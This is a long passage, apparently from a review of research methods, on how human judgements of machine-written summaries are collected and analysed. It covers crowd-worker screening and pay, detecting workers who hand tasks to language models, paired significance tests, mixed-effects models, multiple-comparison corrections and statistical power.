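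Minimum completion times can filter out the worst work. Gillick and Liu rejected any task completed in under 25 seconds, which removed nearly 30 per cent of the work. Most of the rejected tasks had identical scores, usually all 10s. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated how long each text would take to read at 130 words a minute, or more than four and a half minutes for a 600-word news article. But in one of their experiments, removing workers who had been too fast or had completed fewer than three tasks barely changed agreement.

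Asking annotators for written reasons lets researchers check their judgements, but it can also influence those judgements. The Upwork annotators in *STORYSUMM* had to give a reason only when they rejected a sentence, so accepting a doubtful one took less effort. Also asking for the passage that supports each accepted sentence could make the effort more equal, but would add a lot of work.

### What pay does

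Gillick and Liu tried paying 7 cents and 10 cents per task, and had to reject more of the work at the higher price. They suggest that low pay attracts people who care less about the money and are willing to take more time. They describe this as a trade-off, because fewer workers accepted the lower-paid task. They give no figures for the difference.

Another explanation is that a fixed price per task rewards speed. Gillick and Liu allow five minutes for assessing one summary. A worker who took that long on a 7-cent task would earn 84 cents an hour, while one who finished in 25 seconds would earn about $10 an hour. Raising the price to 10 cents would give the faster worker another $4.32 an hour and the slower worker another 36 cents.

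Paying by the hour, or setting the price from a realistic estimate of the time, removes some of this pressure. It doesn't guarantee good judgements, since SummEval's workers earned $12 an hour and their judgements were still poor. Subbiah and colleagues paid each Upwork annotator $100 for all 96 summaries. The researchers spent about ten hours on their own expert labels, and an annotator who took as long would have earned $10 an hour. The Upwork annotators found far more errors than the Mechanical Turk workers, so the hourly rate alone probably doesn't explain the quality of the work.

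### The search for high-agreement workers

Zhang and colleagues tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers, in four rounds of 50, to find good annotators before the main study instead of discarding bad answers afterwards.

In the first stage, workers learned to answer yes or no for six properties of a summary, including faithfulness and relevance (which the paper calls saliency). They then judged three summaries, and the researchers checked these answers against their own. Only 26 workers passed the attention check and made no more than one mistake. In the second stage, these workers could rate the relevance of 40 summaries on a 10-point scale, which took about an hour. Seven never started, seven dropped out and 12 finished, so 6 per cent of the original group passed both stages.

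Everyone who finished the second stage passed, so it selected workers for persistence rather than accuracy. One of the 12 workers submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article and disagreed with nearly everyone else. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the selected workers agreed with each other more than three researchers who did the same task. The highest kappa between two workers was 0.55, against 0.27 for the researchers. But 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers only three, so the workers had many more chances for one pair to reach a high kappa.

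In the main test, annotators judged how much of the information in a system's summary was covered by a reference summary, and vice versa. Eight of the 12 workers completed all 30 tasks.

| Annotators | Alpha | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected workers | 0.53 | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| CloudResearch's workers | 0.51 | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| Unselected workers, filtered afterwards by a statistical model | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
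| Unselected workers, no filter | 0.08 | – | – |

The statistical model, MACE, estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. Filtering with it raised agreement but removed about four-fifths of the 276 unselected workers.

Selecting workers clearly raised their agreement, but there is no sign that it made their answers correct. On 50 sampled questions, the selected workers' scores were unrelated to the experts', though the intervals are too wide to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', so the experts' scores were at least partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues accept that their procedure doesn't ensure correctness and suggest adding a separate check for it.

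Finding the 12 workers cost $514 (about $43 each), including $119 in Amazon fees. The qualification test paid $1, or about $2 an hour by the paper's figures, and 174 of the 200 workers did not advance beyond it. A long test makes the main study cheaper partly because rejected candidates work for very little.

The CloudResearch workers in this experiment came from Mechanical Turk, so their results may not hold for Connect. Subbiah and colleagues' test likewise does not show how Prolific would compare. A research group moving to a new panel could have a few candidate workers judge summaries in which experts have already identified the errors, and count how many of the errors they find. The group could use the 96 labelled summaries in *STORYSUMM* for this, as long as candidates don't look up the answers.

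### Workers who use language models

A worker who passes every screening test may still give the task to a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happened in a writing task. Around 1 June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

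Commercial detectors did not work well enough. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers produced with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own detector on 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts and on human texts, including 128 summaries from an experiment published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The detector classified 99 per cent of held-out summaries correctly, and 97 per cent when the abstracts were also absent from the training data.

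The detector classified 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as machine-written, or 46 per cent (confidence interval 31 to 61 per cent). With a stricter threshold, it flagged 15, or 33 per cent (20 to 45 per cent). News coverage of the marketplace's closure repeated the higher figure. TechSpot, for example, reported that 46 per cent of workers used AI for the platform's tasks, although the study covered only 44 people and one task.

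Records of the workers' typing gave some independent support for the detector's results. The detector classified all five summaries that contained no pasted text as human, though five cases are only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. At the stricter threshold, it flagged ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract, which suggests that workers had pasted them from somewhere other than the source.

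The detector is also hard to reproduce for a new task. Veselovsky and colleagues already had answers that people had certainly written themselves, but researchers starting now would have to collect such answers under supervision. A detector trained on one model's style may also miss text from another model.

Veselovsky and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply to tasks that suit language models less. Workers may have less reason to use a model for rating summaries, since clicking "5" takes much less effort than copying an article and a summary into a chatbot. If they do use one, a score from 1 to 5 has no text for a detector to analyse, so researchers would have to look for indirect signs, such as workers copying the source or answering faster than a person could read. Asking workers to give written reasons for their scores provides some text to check, but a model can write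 those too. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers had also found bots on Mechanical Turk by 2022.

If several workers use the same language model, their answers will tend to agree, even where the model is wrong. High agreement could then hide the problem, and the study would report the model's output as human judgement.

### What crowds do well

Crowds make large studies affordable. Gillick and Liu estimate that a careful judge needs 25 minutes to read the documents on one topic and 5 minutes for each summary. At that rate, one judge would need almost 48 hours to assess eight systems on 44 topics. Their crowd study collected two judgements of every summary for $55, though the workers did not read the documents. A few experts would have found it very hard to produce a collection as large as Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' RoSE.

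A large group also gives each person's taste less weight, which matters most for relevance. Three summarisation researchers may agree on what a good summary of the Harwick item contains, but they are a poor sample of the people who use the pool or pay for its repairs. For relevance judgements, researchers should recruit a range of the intended readers. A screening test that admits only people who share the experts' views could remove the differences the researchers want to study.

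Crowd workers do best with narrow questions. Gillick and Liu suggested in 2010 that the Pyramid method might suit non-experts because it separates content from style. RoSE's workers and Cattan and colleagues' trained workers both worked with small units of text, and their results support this.

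## Testing whether one system is rated better than another

When researchers average the annotators' ratings for each system, one average is nearly always higher. The gap may reflect a real difference between the systems, but it may also reflect which documents and annotators happened to be chosen.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the two systems would get the same average rating if every suitable annotator rated summaries of every suitable document. The p-value is the probability of a difference in average ratings at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

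If the systems are equal, this rule produces a false positive, or type I error, 5 per cent of the time, provided the test's assumptions hold. Missing a real improvement is a type II error. In his doctoral thesis, *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Steen considers type I errors more worrying because they make researchers believe in an improvement that doesn't exist.

A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the systems have a 4 per cent chance of being equal. Suppose researchers test 100 new systems at the 0.05 significance level, of which 80 are no different from their rivals and 20 are better, and the tests detect half of the real improvements. They would get about 4 false positives and 10 true ones, so 29 per cent of their significant results would be false. A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference, since a large enough study can make a trivial difference significant.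 A high p-value does not show that two systems are equally good, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Why both systems should summarise the same documents

Some articles are easier to summarise than others, so a system that gets the easy ones will look better than it is. Assigning articles at random removes this bias but not the noise in the ratings. Giving both systems the same articles removes the bias and much of the noise.

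A paired test uses the difference between the two systems' ratings on each document, which makes the comparison more precise when those ratings are positively correlated. Suppose each system's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point across documents, and the two systems' ratings on the same document have a correlation of 0.75. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1.41 if the systems had summarised unrelated documents. Researchers would need four times as many documents per system to get equal precision from unrelated documents.

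### Four tests of the same ten differences

In a hypothetical study of 10 documents, with one rating per summary, system A scores one point higher than system B on six documents, one point lower on one, and the same on three. A's mean rating is therefore 0.5 points higher than B's.

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the amount by which chance would typically move it:

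t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of documents).

Here t is 0.5 / (0.71/√10), or 2.24. With 10 documents, t has to exceed 2.26 for significance, so p is just above 0.05. The test assumes that the mean difference would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) over repeated samples. That is usually reasonable with 100 documents but doubtful with 10 differences that are all −1, 0 or 1.

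The sign-flip permutation test does not require the differences to follow a normal distribution. If it makes no difference which system wrote which summary, B could just as easily have won by a point on a document where A did. The researcher therefore flips the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as lopsided as the real one. The three ties stay at zero, and the other seven documents have 2⁷, or 128, patterns of signs. A wins all seven documents in one pattern and six documents in seven patterns. Another eight patterns favour B equally strongly, so p is 16/128, or 0.125.

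With 100 documents there are far too many patterns to list, so researchers try a random selection of them. Steen gives the formula for this version, the approximate randomisation test:

p = (1 + random patterns at least as extreme) / (1 + random patterns tried).

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops ties, ranks the remaining differences by absolute size, and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. It gives less weight to a single huge difference than a t-test does. It assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero. In this example all seven differences have the same size and therefore the same rank, so the exact test again gives 0.125. Software that uses a large-sample approximation can return about 0.06 for the same data.

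The paired bootstrap draws 10 documents at random, with replacement, from the 10 in the study, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the mean difference in this new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the means run from 0.1 to 0.9, an interval that excludes zero.

| Test | Main assumption, besides independent documents | Result |
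|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is roughly normal | p = 0.052 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Differences are symmetric around zero if the systems are equal | p = 0.125 |
| Sign-flip permutation | Swapping the systems' names changes nothing if they are equal | p = 0.125 |
| Paired bootstrap | The sample closely resembles the population | 95% interval 0.1 to 0.9 |

The difference is significant only under the bootstrap, which is the least trustworthy of the four here because intervals of this kind tend to be too narrow in small samples. *HARPA* (2025), a paper on a system that proposes research ideas, nevertheless used the bootstrap as its main test of expert ratings, partly because it considered the method suitable for small samples. Its bootstrap test was also one-sided, testing only for gains. Experts rated the new system's ideas 0.45 points lower for novelty, and the bootstrap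 p-value was 0.937. A two-sided test would have given about 0.13, close to the 0.107 reported for the Wilcoxon test.

Researchers should choose the test and its direction before they see the ratings. Running all four and reporting the most favourable result raises the false positive rate above the stated 5 per cent.

### Thirty ratings that contain ten differences

Suppose three annotators rate the same 20 summaries and give identical ratings. A researcher who treats the results as 30 independent differences has 18 wins for A, 3 losses and 9 ties. The mean difference is still 0.5, and the extra ratings add no information about how the systems would perform on other documents. Yet the permutation test's p-value falls from 0.125 to about 0.0015, and the t-test's falls to about 0.0004.

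Real annotators are rarely identical, but they agree to some extent because they are reading the same text. If the differences given by any two annotators for the same document have a correlation of r, then n ratings from k annotators per document are worth roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With three annotators, 30 differences are worth 10 if r is 1, 15 if r is 0.5 and 30 only if r is 0.

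The document is a grouping factor, meaning that judgements sharing a document are statistically dependent. Averaging each summary's three ratings before running the test accounts for this dependence, and in the example it brings p back to 0.125. The annotator is also a grouping factor, because one person's tastes affect every summary they rate, and averaging by document does not remove this dependence.

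Suppose the public rates two systems equally on average, but individual annotators' preferences between them vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average preference of three annotators will then typically be about 0.17 points away from zero. If those three people judge 100 documents, and the averaged differences vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the t-test's standard error is only 0.10. It leaves out the annotators' average preference because that preference is the same for every document. A false positive then occurs about a third of the time. With 400 documents and the same three people, the rate rises to nearly 60 per cent, because the extra documents let the test detect those three people's average preference more precisely.

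Researchers usually claim that a system is better in general, so they need to know whether people other than those three annotators would also have preferred it. The result shows only that those three did, which would be enough if they were the summaries' only readers.

### Steen and Markert's false positives

Steen and Markert measured the problem by simulating ratings, with variation estimated from real annotators. They took a statistical model fitted to their seven-point ratings of coherence and repetition and removed all the differences between systems, but kept the differences between documents and between annotators, including each annotator's liking for particular systems. They used the model to generate ratings for 100 documents with three judgements per summary, and applied the t-test and the approximate randomisation test. They varied the total number of annotators from 3 to 300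 and ran 2,000 trials of each design.

When three annotators judged everything, the tests showed a significant difference in about 40 per cent of trials instead of the correct 5 per cent. Switching from the t-test to the randomisation test did not help, because both assume that the differences are independent. With 60 annotators in blocks, as in Steen and Markert's own study, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. It fell to 5 per cent only when each annotator judged a single document and the researchers averaged the ratings for each document. Steen and Markert call that design unrealistic because of the cost of recruiting and instructing so many people.

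The 40 per cent false-positive rate depends on how much the annotators' tastes differed, and the ratings came from crowd workers judging qualities of style. Trained annotators checking names and numbers against a source may differ less, which would lower the rate. For relevance, the rate could be just as high, because readers want different things from the same article. Steen argues in his thesis that the advice on design and analysis also applies to judgements of content.

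### Averaging into independent blocks

Steen and Markert propose two remedies. The simpler one is to average the ratings until the resulting values are independent. In their block design, each annotator worked on only one block of five articles, so a researcher can average the ratings within each block to get a single difference between any two systems. The 20 blocks give 20 independent differences, which are suitable for a permutation test.

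Researchers have to plan for separate blocks before collecting ratings. If crowd workers can judge as many summaries as they like, their work overlaps and the data may not divide into blocks. If three people judge everything, there is only one block and therefore only one difference, so no test is possible.

A bootstrap can also account for groups by resampling whole groups. *Averaging Bias* used scores for individual sentences but resampled whole summaries 2,000 times, because sentences in the same summary are related. Researchers comparing systems can resample whole blocks.

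### A model with a term for each influence

The second remedy is a mixed-effects model, which keeps the individual ratings and estimates how much of their variation comes from each source. Steen and Markert used an ordered logit model, which is designed for ratings:

logit P(Y ≤ c) = threshold_c − (system effect + annotator effect + document effect).

- Y is the rating, and P(Y ≤ c) is the probability that it is c or lower.
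- The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size.
- The thresholds mark the boundaries between neighbouring ratings, so a five-point scale has four. The model estimates them from the data, and they need not be evenly spaced.
- The system effect is what the researcher wants to know. Steen and Markert set it to zero for the human-written references and estimated one value for each machine system relative to them.
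- The annotator effect covers how generous a person is overall and how far that person favours each system.
- The document effect likewise covers how well all the summaries of a document score and how well each system copes with it.

The model treats system effects as fixed, and annotators and documents as random draws from larger populations whose effects average zero. The uncertainty about the system effects therefore reflects the possibility that other annotators and documents could have given different results.

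The invented example below uses thresholds of −3, −2, −0.5 and 1. The logit of the reference getting a 4 or lower is 1, which is a probability of 73 per cent, so the probability of a 5 is 27 per cent. A system effect of 1 lowers that logit to 0, which raises the probability of a 5 to 50 per cent.

| Probability of each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, average annotator and document | 5% | 7% | 26% | 35% | 27% |
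| System with an effect of 1 | 2% | 3% | 13% | 32% | 50% |
| Reference, annotator with an effect of −1 | 12% | 15% | 35% | 26% | 12% |

To compare systems i and j, the researcher divides the difference between their estimated effects by its standard error:

z = (effect i − effect j) / √(variance i + variance j − 2 × covariance of i and j).

The variances measure the uncertainty of each estimate. The covariance is needed because all the effects are estimated relative to the same reference summaries, so their errors are correlated. For a single comparison, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

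*Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by people from different backgrounds, to test whether those backgrounds affect the ratings. The result depended on whether the model included an annotator term. With a term for the item but none for the annotator, non-binary annotators' ratings were 0.235 points lower than the comparison group's (p = 0.0001). With an annotator term, the difference was similar, at 0.229 points, but its standard error rose from 0.060 to 0.215 and the p-value rose to 0.29. The standard error was smaller in the first model because it in effect treated ratings by the same person as if they came from different people.

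That reanalysis needed only a term for each annotator's overall harshness. In a comparison of systems, harshness largely cancels out if each annotator rates every system. A model that includes only harshness will still produce too many false positives, because it ignores annotators' tendencies to favour particular systems.

Mixed-effects models are harder to use than a t-test. According to *CAFE* (2026), which describes a framework for evaluating multi-component AI systems, Python has no standard tool for fitting these models to ordinal or yes-or-no ratings, so the framework passes the data to R. Complicated models can also fail to converge, and three annotators are too few for any model to estimate reliably how much people's tastes vary.

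### Ordered scores treated as numbers

Calculating a mean rating assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. For factual consistency, a 5 might mean no errors and a 4 one small error, while summaries rated 2 or 3 are all unusable. Suppose system A always scores 4, while system B scores 5 on half the documents and 2 on the rest. A has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.5. If a reader thinks the step from 4 to 5 matters three times as much as each of the others, a 5 should count as 7, and B then has the higher mean, 4.5 against 4.0.

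Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, review this problem in human-computer interaction research. They cite evidence that treating ordered scores as numbers can cause false positives, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups' averages. They point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also assumes a one-point gap is the same size everywhere on the scale, because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences. Many researchers choose the test because they believe it avoids this assumption.

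This objection affects the interpretation of a significant result more than the rate of false positives. If the two systems are interchangeable, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, whatever numbers the scale uses. The signed-rank and permutation tests therefore keep their 5 per cent error rate as long as the documents are independent. But systems can be equal without being interchangeable. If one is steady and the other erratic, as A and B are here, whether they count as equal depends on the spacing of the scale.

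Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which include the ordered logit. They found that 94 papers from a leading conference in 2024 applied a test or model to ordered data 594 times, but used a cumulative link model only 10 times.

The choice between an ordinal and a linear model often makes little practical difference. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how well machine-written and human-written labels fitted concepts inside a language model. In an ordinal (cumulative link) model, the odds of a higher rating were 2.38 times as high for the machine-written labels (interval 1.23 to 4.01). In a mixed model that treated the ratings as ordinary numbers, the machine-written labels scored 0.47 points higher (interval 0.28 to 0.65). Ignoring differences between annotators is usually a more serious mistake than choosing the wrong one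 of these models, so a linear model with the right annotator and document terms is safer than an ordinal model without them.

### Comparing several systems at once

Comparing every pair of five systems takes 10 tests. If no system is really better than another and each test uses the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, if the tests were independent. Tests that share a system are not independent, so the actual chance is about 29 per cent, still far above the 5 per cent level of a single test.

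Holm's correction works with any set of p-values. The researcher sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the set at or below 5 per cent.

Experts in *HARPA* rated 11 properties. The bootstrap p-values were below 0.05 for differences in two of them, grounding in the literature (0.002) and feasibility (0.017). Under Holm's correction, the difference in grounding is still significant because 0.002 is below 0.05/11, or 0.0045, but the difference in feasibility is not, because 0.017 is above 0.05/10, or 0.005. With the Wilcoxon p-values of 0.017 and 0.016, neither difference is significant after correction.

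Tukey's correction is for comparing every system with every other. It is based on how far apart the highest and lowest average ratings of several equally good systems are likely to be by chance. For five systems in a large study, it raises the required z from 1.96 to about 2.73. Steen and Markert applied it to their ordered logit results. Several systems shared a place in the ranking because the differences between them were not significant. For repetition, BART's average of 5.85 was not significantly different from the pointer generator's 5.63 or the references' 6.14.

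Comparing every pair among five systems takes 10 comparisons. A researcher who only wants to know whether a new system beats the four older ones needs just four and can use a milder correction, but has to decide this before seeing the results. If the five systems are rated on four properties, there are up to 40 comparisons, and correcting within each property still leaves a higher chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper than within any one property.

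Some researchers accept a few false positives in exchange for finding more real differences. They can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant, rather than the chance of getting any. At the 5 per cent level, about one in 20 of these differences may be false on average.

### Intervals and Bayesian estimates

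A 95 per cent confidence interval is much more informative than a p-value alone because it shows how large the difference between two systems might be. In the ten-document example, the t-test result is not significant, and the corresponding interval runs from about −0.01 to 1.01, so the systems might be equal or a full point apart.

Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one system is better. It begins with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible difference was before the study, and updates it with the ratings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for instance, reports a probability of 0.99 that a machine-written label gets higher ratings than a human-written one. Many readers wrongly think that a p-value gives this kind of probability. According to Steen, other researchers have proposed replacing p-values with Bayesian analysis because people so often misinterpret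 p-values.

A Bayesian analysis can also support the conclusion that two systems are practically the same. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations of AI predictions, defines a range of effects too small to matter and reports how much of the probability falls inside it. It does this because failing to reject the null hypothesis does not establish that there is no effect.

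The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior. In the ten-document example, A won six of the seven documents that were not tied. If every possible win rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better is about 96 per cent. A sceptic who starts as though each system had won nine documents in an earlier study would put it at 84 per cent. The two probabilities would be nearly the same with hundreds of documents, but many studies of summaries use too few.

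Steen replies that the dependence between judgements must be modelled properly under either approach. If the researcher again counts three identical annotators as separate evidence, the 96 per cent becomes 99.96 per cent, the same kind of error that lowered the p-value to 0.0015. Someone who announces a winner whenever an interval excludes zero is still making yes-or-no decisions and needs to allow for multiple comparisons. Intervals and Bayesian estimates are better ways to report a result if the model behind them includes the annotators and the documents.

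### What summarisation papers do now

The survey in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* covered 2017 to 2019, and about half of the studies in it had no significance test or other measure of uncertainty. In his thesis, Steen repeated the survey on a small scale with papers from two conferences in 2024. Of the 23 that presented new summarisation systems, eight included a human evaluation. Only one of the eight ran a significance test, and that test did not account for grouping factors.

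A larger review, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge longer machine-written texts, including 26 on summarisation. Only 9 per cent of the papers reported any statistical measures for the human evaluation, even though the review counted any information at all.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in the tests they use. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) uses paired t-tests on its human ratings. Human-written summaries scored significantly higher than those of every system on most properties, but the difference in faithfulness was not significant for two of the systems. This does not show that those two are as faithful as people. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) had 40 Prolific workers rate several systems' summaries of 20 meetings,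 and used a one-way analysis of variance, which compares all the averages at once as if every rating came from a different person and a different meeting. Ignoring the workers' shared tastes makes false positives more likely, while ignoring the fact that the systems summarised the same meetings makes real differences harder to detect, so it is hard to say which way the result is off.

Other papers rely on agreement between annotators. *ThreadSumm* (2026), on summaries of online discussions, concludes that its method performed better on coherence and coverage, and supports this with average ratings and alphas of 0.67 and 0.82. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) reports a rise in factual reliability from 3.72 to 4.08 and a kappa of 0.71 among three evaluators. Agreement shows that the annotators judged these summaries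 similarly, but a significance test or confidence interval is needed to assess whether the difference would appear again with other documents and annotators.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* has the most careful analysis of these recent papers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared human-written summaries with those of five language models. They applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to paired scores for the same source and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple comparisons. The human-written summaries were rated significantly more informative and faithful than those of each model, with p below 0.01 after correction. For conciseness, only one of the five differences was significant.

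The test has no annotator term, although at most 167 people supplied three sets of ratings for each of the 1,820 sources. On average, each person rated more than 30 sources. Some sources are also not independent of each other. The researchers pooled five datasets, and 720 of the sources are European Union laws in 24 languages. The full test set apparently has the same 188 laws in every language, so some laws must appear more than once among the 720. The results for informativeness and faithfulness probably hold, because the gaps were large and many people took part. Three of the coherence results, with corrected p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, could lose significance in a model that included annotators and laws.

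Readers often cannot check for such problems. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how papers on language technology describe their annotation, found that between 2022 and 2025 the total number of annotators was missing in 32 per cent of cases and the number of items per annotator in 75 per cent.

Researchers who study evaluation have also given the subject less attention. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published since 1981. None of the 80 from 2022 to 2024 dealt with the reliability of statistical tests, although two major groups of conferences ask about statistical uncertainty in their author checklists.

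## Sample size, statistical power and repeated studies

A study that is too small can miss a real improvement even if it uses the right test. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which means a study would miss such a difference one time in five.

Power depends on the size of the difference, the spread of the ratings, and the numbers of documents and annotators. If two systems summarise the same documents and annotators' tastes play no part, the number of documents needed for 80 per cent power is roughly

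documents = (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)².

To compare two systems rated on the same documents, a study needs about (2.8 × s / d)² documents, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems' ratings on each document and d is the average difference the study aims to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. If s is 1 point, the study needs 196 documents to detect a difference of 0.2 points and 784 to detect one of 0.1. If clearer instructions halved s, 49 documents would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points.

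### Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent

Suppose that 10 per cent of an old system's summaries are inconsistent with their sources, and 5 per cent of a new system's. If each system summarises its own random sample of documents, the number of documents per system is

n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.05 and p is their average, 0.075, which gives about 435 documents per system. With 100 per system, the power is only about 27 per cent. Detecting a fall from 20 to 5 per cent needs only about 76 documents per system.

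If both systems summarise the same documents, researchers can use McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data. It uses only the documents on which exactly one system makes an error. If s is their share of all documents, the number needed is

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − (p₁ − p₂)²))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

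| How the two systems' errors overlap | Documents where only one system errs | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are unrelated | 14% | About 438 |
| Both systems err on 3.5% of documents | 8% | About 249 |
| The new system errs only where the old one does | 5% | About 155 |

Pairing, or evaluating both systems on the same documents, halves the number of documents needed even when the systems' errors are unrelated, though annotators still judge as many summaries. Pairing helps more when both systems often make errors on the same documents.

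These figures hold only if annotators find every error. If they miss half, the observed rates become 5 and 2.5 per cent, and the unpaired comparison needs about 906 documents per system instead of 435.

### How much power published designs have

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues measured power on real data from RoSE, their collection of judgements about small content units. They grouped pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that a summary contains. With the usual 50 to 100 documents, power reached 80 per cent only for systems more than 5 points apart. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, it was about 20 per cent with 100 documents and 50 per cent with 500. By the usual rule of thumb, raising power from 50 to 80 per cent takes about twice as many documents, which here would be roughly 1,000.

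The analysis treats every pair of systems as truly different. If some pairs with small gaps are equally good, their non-significant results are correct, and the power to detect real differences is higher than reported. However, RoSE's annotators agreed unusually well, so ordinary ratings would probably need even more documents.

To study ratings by simulation, Card and colleagues first collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large language-technology conference. In 69 per cent of the experiments, annotators judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three annotators per item.

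To estimate the power of such designs, they assumed a true difference between two systems, then repeatedly simulated ratings and tested them for significance. Power is the share of simulations that gave a significant result in the right direction. They estimated the variation between items and between annotators, including how much individual annotators favour one system, from several large sets of real ratings, only some of which were of summaries.

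With the larger, more typical amount of variation, three annotators and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. With less variation, the 100-item design still needed ten or more annotators per item to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 points. In Tang and colleagues' study of factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail, BART's average rating was only 0.13 points above PEGASUS's.

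Low power also exaggerates the differences that studies detect. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, 65 per cent of people prefer system B. A survey of 25 people has about 30 per cent power to detect this preference, and the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72 per cent) choose B. Every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates its lead. If journals and conferences favour significant results, the published record will overstate it too.

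The choice of statistical model can increase statistical power. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, ran similar simulations in which each participant saw only 25 items. A mixed model for ordered ratings detected differences about as well with 50 items as a linear mixed model did with 100. They generated the data from an ordered model, which favours the ordered analysis, so its advantage may be smaller on real ratings. They also found less noise in ratings from annotators given clearer definitions and training.

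### More documents or more judgements of each summary

In a crossed design, several annotators judge the same summaries. In a nested design, each annotator gets a different set of documents and judges every system's summaries of them, so each summary gets one judgement.

Steen and Markert compared the two designs in simulations based on their ratings of coherence and repetition. They kept the total number of judgements the same and gave each annotator five documents. The nested design always had more power, especially when the total was small. In a separate simulation with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, power fell sharply when only a few annotators made all the judgements.

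A simple formula explains both results. The uncertainty in the difference between two systems has a variance of

a²/annotators + d²/documents + e²/readings.

Here *a* measures how much annotators differ in how strongly they prefer one system over the other, *d* measures how much the gap between the systems varies between documents, and *e* is the remaining noise. A reading is one annotator reading one document and rating both summaries. The table gives the power to detect a true difference of 0.2 points with 300 readings if *a* is 0.3, *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 1.

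| Design | Annotators | Documents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people read everything | 3 | 100 | 18% |
| Groups of three share five documents | 60 | 100 | 65% |
| Each person has five separate documents | 60 | 300 | 76% |
| Each person has four separate documents and shares one with two others | 60 | 260 | 73% |

Most of the gain comes from having more people, and a smaller part from having more documents. The figure for three people is optimistic, because three people are too few for a test to estimate well how much tastes vary.

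Card and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, which is to use more workers per item. Steen and Markert, however, asked how to distribute a fixed number of judgements. In Card and colleagues' simulations, every worker rated every item, so adding workers per item also increased the total number of workers and judgements.

The nested design takes more work when each new document needs preparation. Tripling the number of documents in RoSE would have tripled the work of writing content units. It also takes more effort to recruit and instruct 60 people than three.

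A fully nested study cannot measure agreement, because no two people judge the same summary. It is also unsuitable for labelling individual summaries, for example to test an automatic metric, since one careless answer would become the label. Researchers who need reliable labels for every summary should assign each set of documents to a group of annotators, as Steen and Markert did in their experiment.

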